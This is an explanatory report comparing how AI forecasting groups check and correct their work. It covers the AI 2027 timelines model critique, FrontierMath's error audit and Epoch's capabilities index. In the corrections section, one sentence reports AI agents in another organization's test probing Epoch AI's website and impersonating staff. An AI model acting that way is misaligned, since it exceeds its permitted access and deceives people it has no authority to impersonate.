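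Playing out a scenario as a game can show its writers things they wouldn't have thought of alone. Someone who works in Congress may react to an AI emergency in ways a forecaster wouldn't expect, and a plan that seems sensible may fail when another player has a reason to resist it. If several groups independently make the same unexpected move, the writers have good reason to consider including it in the scenario.

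But the exercises can't validate the forecast. They start after AI has automated coding and begun to speed up AI research, which are the most disputed steps in the story. Most sessions end in superintelligence, but it would be circular to treat that as evidence that superintelligence is near. The project says it starts there because April 2027 is the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction. The exercises therefore explore the more speculative half, which has no right answer to compare the results with. The players also aren't presidents or generals, they risk nothing, and 25 or 30 sessions are too few to estimate how likely a war is.

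### The forecasters who disagreed

The AI Futures Project also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for estimates and published them, even though FutureSearch's dates were later than the authors'. In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Their main method starts with the date when they expect AI to reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work. The table gives each forecaster's median for every gap, in months at the 2024 rate of AI progress.

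| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialized skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Median date from this model** | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
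| **Median date, all things considered** | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained the differences in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He said the biggest disagreement was about feedback. Current systems learn from human raters or from automatic tests of their code. If a task takes a person six months, he argued, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or verify the AI's answer, and can't easily shorten this. FutureSearch also expected the cost of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, whereas *AI 2027* had started from roughly fiftyfold. FutureSearch pushed its final date back by about another year because governments might intervene, or companies might stumble or have other priorities.

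FutureSearch published its objections on its own site on the day *AI 2027* came out. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) praised the project but forecast that its events, if they happened at all, would come much later. They thought *AI 2027* probably underestimated how long real experiments take, and complained that it set aside early government intervention, which might be the most important consideration, for the sake of the story.

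Publishing the disagreement is better than most refereeing in one way, because readers can see how far the dissenters differ on each step. A journal would normally have kept the argument between the referees, the editor and the authors. But FutureSearch co-wrote the supplement, so it wasn't really a referee, and Schwarz wrote that it had adopted and endorsed the authors' method. It put different numbers into the same model, so its forecast couldn't reveal a fault in the model's structure.

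The dissent also had little effect on the story most people read. A commenter on *Comments on AI 2027*, a critical LessWrong post, points out that the FutureSearch forecasters didn't write the scenario. Schwarz noted that the headline result came from the model alone, before anyone had adjusted for the factors it left out. Readers had to open the supplement to learn that professional forecasters expected the first major milestone about six years later than it happens in the story.

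### What is known about AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has given fewer details about *AI 2040*. Its introduction lists conversations with experts at the major American AI companies, more tabletop exercises, and discussions with policymakers and national security experts, but doesn't say how many of each there were. The authors also tested their policy with what they call scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy succeeds. They argue that most AI policy proposals would fail this test. Few policy writers have to work through such awkward details, but here the people who designed the policy also decided whether the story was plausible.

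The launch post reports a year of work and promises to respond to critics, but it doesn't describe who reviewed drafts. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog soon noticed that a footnote had world output growing by "200x orders of magnitude", apparently instead of 200 times. Any careful reader could have caught this typo. Another commenter thought the authors had neglected politics and asked why they never considered the US government simply taking over the AI companies, which is the sort of question an editor might have sent to a political scientist.

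A self-publishing group can document its process more fully. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote a long methods page for its own AI scenarios. Its staff chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research, and reduced the 512 possible combinations to about ten types of future. They give examples of the combinations they discarded, with reasons. They also convened an independent expert group, held structured feedback sessions and revised the scenarios over several months. The think tank still chose its own experts, but critics can see where it made judgments and challenge them.

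### Epoch AI's published methods

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a procedure for checking that a report is correct before release. The closest thing is a policy Sevilla described in June 2022, when a forum user asked whether the group's work might encourage companies to build larger models. At the time, any staff member could object to a planned paper or blog post, and the team would then discuss it.

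That check covered whether publishing could do harm, not whether the work was accurate. It rarely changed anything at the last stage. In another answer in the same discussion, Epoch AI recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces, none of which led to a substantive change. On at least three other occasions, though, the group had dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Epoch has grown a lot since then, so the policy may have changed.

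Epoch AI's main contribution to quality control is letting others repeat its work. It commits to publishing all its research by default and to showing how it reached its conclusions. It has 26 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, one of which contains the code and data needed to reproduce a data insight on computing power and robots. For five of the benchmarks it runs, it publishes task definitions that it describes as extremely close to the code it used. One is FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch keeps most of these problems private so that AI developers can't train on them, which means outsiders can inspect how it ran the test but can't repeat it in full.

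Outsiders also comment on some of the work. In the acknowledgements for one dataset, Epoch AI thanks two named outsiders for their suggestions. It also reports that its paying partners provide feedback that improves its output. A client with a business in chips or energy may know a great deal about the field, but isn't a neutral judge of what Epoch should conclude.

None of the three groups describes AI models as part of its formal review, although staff may well use them informally. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher proposed regularly testing AI on tasks that people really do at work, and tried this on his own job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own office tasks and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that misses that standard can still be useful for finding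 inconsistent figures or a slip like the one in the *AI 2040* footnote, but Epoch's result is a good reason not to let one replace a human reviewer.

### The same checks beside refereeing

| | Refereeing | Forethought | *AI 2027* | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers? | An editor | Authors and colleagues | The authors | Probably the staff |
| Are they independent? | Usually | Mostly not | Some were | Mostly unknown |
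| Can they block release? | They advise an editor who can | Apparently not | No | In 2022, staff could object on grounds of harm |
| Are their reports public? | Usually not | No | No, apart from FutureSearch's | No |
| Is dissent recorded? | Rarely | Only if staff publish it | Yes, for FutureSearch's forecasts | No known practice |

Journals do clearly better in the first three rows. *AI 2027* had perhaps fifty times as many reviewers as a typical journal article, but none of them could require anyone to examine the timelines model.

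Journals generally do no better than these institutes in the last two rows, and *AI 2027* did better than most journals. With fairly little effort, an institute could go further by asking two people who doubt a report's central claim to review it, then publishing their main objections and the authors' answers beside the text. Nobody would need the power to stop publication, and the delay might be only a week or two. A policymaker without the expertise to judge the argument could at least see what informed critics thought was wrong with it.

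## Outside re-analysis of the AI 2027 forecast

In June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of one of the models used to forecast its dates. He had checked both the code and the written explanation. The authors fixed some of the faults he found, disputed others, paid him $500 and replaced the model at the end of the year. His critique is the best-documented outside check of any work by the three groups.

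### How the model produced a date

The story in *AI 2027* depends on when a company builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can replace its best programmers. *AI 2027* uses two models to forecast that date. The benchmarks-and-gaps model uses the seven gaps that FutureSearch also estimated. The time-horizon model is simpler, and most of the argument has been about it.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates it by giving the same tasks to people and models. At 80% success, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. METR found that horizons at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure was based on few data points.

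Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* responds to the complaint that the project's forecasting relies too heavily on extending such lines. It expresses hope that the approach is a little more sophisticated, but calls a straight line a great place for a forecast to start.

Lifland and Jurkovic give these inputs in the model's documentation. The ranges are 80% intervals, and a year of work means 2,000 hours.

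| Input, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes, fixed | 15 minutes, fixed |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
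| Extra time to make it cheap and fast | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

The program drew a value for each uncertain input, calculated a date, and repeated this many times to get a spread of dates. It also subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than they sell.

AI 2027 also assumes that AI will speed up AI research well before it can do all the coding. Software progress therefore accelerates during the simulation, which makes the predicted dates earlier. In Lifland's version, the rate of progress rises from about 1.1 times its 2024 level at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives.

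### The arithmetic of shrinking doublings

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Many curves fit that description. Lifland and Jurkovic chose one in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and gave no range for the 10%.

If the first doubling takes *T* months, the second takes 0.9*T*, the third 0.81*T*, and so on. The total for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

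*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.9²*T* + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹*T* = 10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total approaches 10*T* but never passes it. With *T* at 4.5 months, any number of doublings fits into 45 months. The illustrative example below uses the documented starting point and median doubling time, and leaves out the research speedup and every other adjustment.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months at a constant rate |
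|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 months of work | 29.3 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 years of work | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 years of work | 43.1 | 135 |

Ten doublings take the horizon almost exactly to Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months. Reaching Lifland's threshold of ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on the curve with shrinking doubling times. The two forecasters' thresholds for how long a task the AI must handle differ by a factor of 80, but on this curve the AI reaches them less than eight months apart.

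The starting point matters just as little. If the horizon had begun at 0.9 seconds instead of 15 minutes, a thousand times shorter, the AI would need ten more doublings, but it would reach Jurkovic's threshold only about ten months later and Lifland's about five months later. If every doubling took the same time, the delay would be 45 months.

It follows from the same formula that the horizon after *t* months is the starting horizon multiplied by (1 − *t*/10*T*)^−6.6, which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 10*T*. The equation stops making sense after that, and titotal got a complex number when he put in a date in 2030.

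The date of this infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. Across the forecast's range for the first doubling time, it falls between 25 and 90 months after the start. At the median doubling time, it would come after 90 months if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, and after 30 months if each were 15% shorter. The April model allowed for uncertainty in the doubling time but treated the 10% as certain.

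### What titotal objected to

titotal's main complaint was that the authors had little reason to prefer this curve. METR's data showed faster growth after 2024, but that could be a blip or a switch to a new steady rate. The authors also argued in the documentation that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent growth look faster than it was, so it counted against their conclusion, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

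To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements. They matched the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible argument about which data points to trust, though he endorsed none of them. Five reached Jurkovic's threshold between mid-2026 and 2031, and the sixth levelled off below it.

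Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, had already noticed the problem with the starting point. He objected that the superexponential trend was so strong that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to artificial general intelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported his objection on their blog a few weeks after the launch. They admitted that their implementation was quick and dirty and wouldn't work from arbitrary starting conditions, but they thought the trend itself was a real possibility.

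Johnson had also run the program with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The median could move that far because more than half of the runs did not use the superexponential curve. So the fault affected the runs that produced many of the earliest dates, but it didn't make the whole model insensitive to its starting point.

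titotal also tested the model by running it backward, which forecasters call backcasting. If a curve describes how AI progress works, it should roughly reproduce the years before the forecast began. This one implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed. But the multiplier was supposed to measure how much AI tools help compared with having none, so it should never fall below 1. Jurkovic himself thought the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

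His sharpest accusation concerned a graph on the *AI 2027* website, in a panel explaining why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph showed a curve rising through METR's data points. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and neither model had produced the curve. Alexander and Kokotajlo had both publicly compared new AI results with the curve. Alexander said those results supported a prediction the group had made, though Kokotajlo said it was far too early to call.

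The benchmarks-and-gaps model had a similar mismatch. Its write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, the research engineering test, and assumed that AI would level off at a score of about 2.0, well above the 1.5 the authors expected from the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit put AI almost at its maximum already, which he didn't believe either. He then found that the simulation never used the curve and relied on dates the forecasters had entered themselves. titotal first claimed that the write-up omitted these dates, but withdrew the claim when he learned they were in a table.

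### What the authors conceded and changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo posted a first reply in June. Lifland wrote then that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but later added a note that it plausibly would. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published its full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which goes through his points one at a time.

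The strange backcast led to the discovery of a bug. The program raised the research multiplier gradually from 1.1 to 8.5 by multiplying the whole number by a constant factor at each step. Halfway through, this gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the method only to the speedup, which is the part of the multiplier above 1. The speedup goes from 0.1 to 7.5 and is √(0.1 × 7.5), or 0.87, halfway through, so the multiplier should have been 1.87 at that point.

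In the model, half of AI progress comes from computing power, which AI research doesn't speed up, so the error in overall progress was smaller. At the midpoint, overall AI progress ran at about 2.0 times the 2024 rate when it should have run at about 1.4 times. Fixing this made the median arrival date nine months later.

Johnson's comments had already led to larger changes in an update dated May 2025. The most important change, which alone added 13 months, was to assume that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

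| Time-horizon model with Lifland's inputs | Median date for a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| April 2025, as published | August 2027 |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 |
| All corrections by December 2025 | November 2029 |

Together the corrections added 27 months and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project argues that such shifts are normal in a young field. It cites a well-known earlier model by Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, in which fixing some parameters moved the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. That may be fair, but it means readers should treat any single date from such a model as accurate to within several years at best.

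The graph also had a bug, which the forecasters found long after the critique. They had meant to make each doubling of the horizon 15% easier, but their code did this for each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. As a result, the curve climbed too fast in 2025, at the edge of what the real model's runs produced. Lifland had planned to use an actual run of the model but ran out of time before the deadline.

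The authors apologized for the bug but think titotal overstated the importance of the mismatch. They argue that the new AI results would have looked even better beside the real model's slower curve, so the wrong graph made their case look weaker than it was. This is true of the growth rate in 2025, but it doesn't support the disputed assumption. A few months of fast growth can't show whether doublings are getting shorter, and the authors accept that the results were little evidence either way.

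The forecasters also conceded that the RE-Bench section had no real point, which they blamed on time pressure. In the documentation, they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### The disagreement that remains

On the main question, the forecasters moved further from titotal. They agreed that their original reasoning about superexponential growth was underdeveloped, but said they should have given such growth a probability of more than 45%.

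They rely mostly on an argument that METR's researchers had also made. METR defines a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI that beats human experts at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must go from minutes to infinity in a finite time, and no constant doubling rate can do that. In April the authors had been less sure that horizons would ever become infinite. titotal found the idea implausible, since a person given an enormous number of years could accomplish a great deal.

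They also argue that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new specialized knowledge, but someone who can manage a thousand-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

The first argument seems sound on its own terms, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins, and the forecast depends on that. Lifland's intuition was that it becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. Going from 15 minutes to a 40-hour week takes more than seven of the ten doublings needed to reach Jurkovic's threshold, so if Lifland is right, most of the doublings would happen at close to the ordinary rate. His May update partly allowed for this by making superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons, with a 25% chance that it applied from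 the start.

He also tried to estimate the rate of shrinkage from his experience of coding, without looking at what his answers would imply. He got doublings about 7% shorter each time when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 30% shorter when he compared weeks with years. No single number fits both, but he couldn't find a better curve that was equally simple, so the new model kept the same form with a median of 8%.

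The authors say that anyone who lowers the initial horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a less capable AI is further back on the curve. That is a reasonable way to use the equation, but the April program let users change one number without the other, with no warning in the documentation.

The AI Futures Project published the rebuilt model on December 31, 2025. It has no RE-Bench component, its simulation begins in 2012 so anyone can compare it with the past, and readers can change its assumptions on a website. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old models did, largely because the authors now expect AI to help less before then.

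The new model's forecast still depends heavily on the assumed shape of the growth curve. When an EA Forum user set it to steady exponential growth, full coding automation didn't arrive until 2042. The same user asked titotal to examine the new version. He replied that he wasn't very excited about revisiting it but would probably look at some point. He most wanted to see its developers test it against real data.

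### Did AI 2027 misdescribe its sources?

Another EA Forum critic argued that AI 2027 repeatedly misrepresents the scientific papers it cites. The critic's example comes from a passage set in early 2027, when the story's AI company gets huge returns from iterated distillation and amplification. In this method, an AI spends extra effort on a problem, often by splitting it into easier parts, and then learns to produce the improved answer directly. Repeating the cycle should make the AI steadily better.

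The disputed sentence, "Self-improvement for general intelligence had seen minor successes before," links to a paper called *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. *Supervising strong learners* proposes a training method and tests it on five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. In the full proposal, a person breaks each problem down, but the experiments used a hand-written algorithm instead. The researchers left "a convincing demonstration" that the method would work for complex real-world tasks "to future work."

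The critic is right about this link. The experiments succeeded, but they were not about general intelligence, so a reader who trusted the sentence would misunderstand what the paper found. It would have been more accurate to say that the method worked on small algorithmic problems.

The rest of the charge is weaker. The critic also faulted AI 2027 for claiming that AI models have become good at verifying subjective work by 2027. That claim is a forecast, so no paper published before 2025 could document it. AI 2027 does need an argument that progress will carry over from mathematics and code to less clear-cut work, and a link to an old paper doesn't supply one, but leaving out an argument isn't misrepresentation. One commenter thought it was poor practice to link to papers that don't support the point, and guessed that the passage was a clumsy way of saying that a better version of the method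 would exist by 2027.

One confirmed example also can't establish a pattern. The passage cites two other papers for the claim that early versions had worked on mathematics and coding, and the critic left those for a later review. A careful reader can check each citation like this in perhaps an hour without access to code, so referees could reasonably do it.

### The case for publishing a flawed model

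The AI 2027 team argue in their reply to titotal that people can't avoid acting on some view of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, accepts a large cost now for benefits spread over decades. If that person ignores AI, they are in effect assuming that it will come late or change little. The team never claimed that anyone should trust their model completely, but they think an explicit model with known faults, adjusted by judgment, is better than judgment alone.

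*The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong post replying to titotal, makes a similar case from outside the project. Its author accepted titotal's technical criticisms and had already set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code. Titotal had also advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, but the author doubted that such plans always exist. In AI policy, someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might join a state government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A compromise could be poor in both cases, so even rough evidence about when advanced AI will arrive is worth having.

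A commenter below the post, who had spent more than a decade in technology forecasting, rated *AI 2027* easily in the top 1% of such reports for quality. The ranking partly reflects the low quality of the others, which the commenter described as usually really bad, even when executives pay $5,000 for one. The commenter also thought people who simply believe a report's conclusion tend to do badly. The value of a report lies in trying out different assumptions and seeing which ones matter.

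That defence fits the interactive model much better than the story. Someone who changes the rate of shrinkage and sees the date move by years learns how uncertain the forecast is. Most people instead read the story, a vivid account of 2027, perhaps with a smooth curve beside it. titotal's complaint was about those readers, some of whom he had seen make life decisions because of the story.

A bad model can also do more harm than no model. An EA Forum commenter gave the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that advocates of austerity in Europe cited before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. The paper might have persuaded fewer people if it had openly presented its numbers as guesses.

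titotal never offered a better forecast, and said that his own would probably be shaky too. The authors and several commenters held this against him. He didn't need one to show that the code was wrong or that the graph didn't match. He would need at least a rough view of the odds to tell people what to do instead, since preparing for extreme uncertainty means one thing if advanced AI has a 2% chance of arriving by 2030 and another if it has a 30% chance.

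### Bets and bounties

The AI Futures Project had invited this kind of criticism from the start. On the scenario's About page, it offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also invites people who disagree with a forecast to bet on it.

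The project honored its offer and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, but these amounts are small for the work involved. titotal wrote his critique in his spare time, and it was nearly as long as the documentation it criticized, with about a dozen original graphs. He also wrote his own scenario, *Slopworld*, in response to the project's contest, though he didn't present it as a forecast.

Kokotajlo and colleagues confirmed two bets within a few weeks of the launch. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI won't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* will turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's earlier scenario. Judges will compare the two as of April 2028, and Kulveit will either win $100 or lose $800.

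Neither bet has reached its deadline. At Kulveit's odds, the project should expect to profit if *AI 2027* has more than a one-in-nine chance of matching the older scenario. The project joked on its blog that taking the bet was "basically giving money away to Jan".

Bounties also reward some criticisms more reliably than others. An error in code is easy to recognize and pay for, but a critic who thinks the whole approach is mistaken gets paid only if the authors, who judge the criticism themselves, are convinced. The bets avoid this problem by using outside judges. However, most of the early offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and the authors said they could only bet on that so many times before it got boring.

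### Relying on volunteers

Open publication worked well here in some respects. The program was only about 300 lines long, and anyone could download it. Johnson found a serious weakness within weeks, and titotal's backcast exposed the nine-month bug about two months after that. Referees rarely run an author's code and could easily have missed the bug. FutureSearch's professional forecasters had also worked with the benchmarks-and-gaps model before release and did not report the bug.

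Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised both sides for this. He thought the way to get such a thoughtful critique is to post a long wrong answer online, then listen and improve the model. Mowshowitz had read drafts of *AI 2027* and may help judge Kulveit's bet, so he isn't a complete outsider.

The forecasters admit that they would have noticed the bug if they had run the model backward. A referee might well have asked for that test, or for the equation of the superexponential curve, which the documentation described only in words. Either request would probably have revealed the problem before launch.

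By the time Johnson's objection appeared on the project's blog, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the authors' interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team had also given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The corrections reached a much smaller audience. The authors say in partial defence that the scenario went viral but the timelines model did not. So most of the scenario's readers probably never heard that one of the models behind its dates had moved by more than two years.

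The checking also depended on one or two people deciding to do it. titotal chose *AI 2027* because it kept spreading, and he examined only the timelines supplement, one of five. A less famous report might contain equally serious errors and never attract someone with the skills and free time to find them. His lack of enthusiasm for the rebuilt model is understandable, but it shows how fragile this kind of checking is.

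The Unjournal, a nonprofit that works mainly on economics and policy research, does this in a more organized way. It pays specialists to evaluate work that is already public, publishes their reports and ratings, and invites the authors to respond. It doesn't accept or reject papers, so an institute could keep publishing on its own website and schedule. It is unclear whether The Unjournal has evaluated a report from any of the three groups. Evaluators of a model like this one would need enough time and money to run the code, since a review of the text alone could miss a bug like the one in the research multiplier.

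## Corrections and revisions the organizations made to their own work

The AI Futures Project changed its timelines model after outsiders found faults in it. Epoch AI and Forethought have also revised published work. The largest correction came from an audit Epoch ran itself.

### How a website can show a change

A journal's erratum, or correction notice, describes what was wrong and links to the article. Journals can be slow to publish one, but readers know what to look for.

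Organizations that publish on their own websites choose how to present corrections, and some formats give readers much more information than others. In 2026 Epoch AI posted a dated warning about one benchmark while it was still checking the problems, then released a numbered second version with a changelog that listed changes by date. It explained a new way of calculating its capabilities index in a separate report. But Epoch AI's list of its latest work shows only the date of the last update for an overview of AI chips, so someone browsing the list learns that the text changed but not how.

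Some edits are even harder to notice. A reader objected to the phrase "exactly how big" in a Forethought paper's description of its plan to forecast the size of a burst of AI progress. The author agreed that "exactly" could suggest false precision, removed it and mentioned the edit in a forum reply. A change this small hardly needs an erratum, but a site's owner can alter a number in the same way. Public web archives keep old copies of many pages, though not from every date.

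A self-hosted record is only as safe as the site that holds it. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI agents in another organization's test had probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but had not reached any private data.

### The errors in FrontierMath

For each problem in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, an AI model submits a short program that returns its answer. The model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, so the score is only meaningful if each problem has just one correct answer and Epoch's answer is correct.

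Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The original estimate was that 7% to 10% of the problems had errors, according to *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, an article on the financial news site Value the Markets.

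On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI warned on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's information page, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human check. It released the corrected version of the benchmark on June 12.

| FrontierMath | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
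| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the human reviewers seem to have found about 30 more faulty problems than the AI did, or more if they rejected some of its flags. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, because the May figure was for fatal errors and the June figure was for errors in general.

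Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate, but Epoch removed seven of its 19 faulty problems and only five of the 128 faulty ones in the easier tiers. Research-level problems are probably harder to repair. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public. Epoch normally scores models on the 41 private ones, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points, and two models a few points apart may differ by only one or two problems.

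Scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts about the audit. This is expected, because a wrong official answer penalizes every model that solves the problem. If all 19 faults in the old Tier 4 had caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, a model that solved everything would have scored only 62%. The real maximum was probably higher, because a model could sometimes guess what an ambiguous question meant.

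The correction also makes progress easy to misread, because anyone who compares an old model's version 1 score with a new model's version 2 score will count part of the correction as an improvement in AI. Epoch published version 2 scores for a selection of notable models, so readers can compare those fairly. Older models outside that selection can't be fairly compared with newer ones, because their scores come from a different version of the test.

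Outsiders could hardly have done this audit. Only twelve of the problems are public, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to a subset of it. Epoch therefore has to check its own answers, and readers have to trust its count of the errors.

The mathematicians' vetting was closer to refereeing than anything else in these groups' work, yet they missed errors in two-fifths of the problems. The BMJ's reviewers did no better at finding planted errors. Someone who would need a day to solve a problem is unlikely to do so just to check another expert's answer. An AI model can attempt all 350 problems, and people can then check those where its answer differs from the official one. The models available when Epoch built the benchmark were probably too weak at such mathematics to help much.

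### A new method for the capabilities index

Epoch AI revised the statistical method behind its capabilities index, the ECI, but kept the underlying approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) had set out. According to Epoch's *Overview*, the index drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026 and gave higher scores to models that did well on the harder ones. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks.

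Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, *α*, controls how quickly the expected score rises as models improve. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

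| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its own difficulty level, and WeirdML gives some information over a much wider range.

Real benchmark scores don't follow the formula exactly, so every ECI value is uncertain. In September 2026, under the old method, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, but that doesn't show how likely it is that Gemini was the more capable model. If Epoch had misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that both models took, both scores could be wrong in the same direction while the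 gap between them was about right.

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry (2026) introduced the replacement on November 4 in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. They said it offered better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown quantity and gives more weight to those that fit the data well. Epoch's program estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by drawing thousands of complete sets of plausible values. An AI model's published ECI is its average across these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two AI models, one can calculate the share of draws in which the first is ahead.

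The program uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, its developer or the computing power behind it, so a model can't rate higher just for being new or expensive. It treats scores near 50% as noisier than those near 0% or 100%, and it estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%, because perfect scores don't show exactly how good a model is.

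Some choices in the method are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw, so these two models have no stated uncertainty, even though Epoch is no surer of their abilities than of other models'. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. A week after the change, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which is itself only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so any uncertainty about the gap between the two fixed models has a larger effect on the new score.

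In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, published less than two weeks after the change, LessWrong user Tim H (2026) pointed out a weakness in a seemingly minor step. The noise formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch records it as 99.9%, and the ECI is sensitive to that choice.

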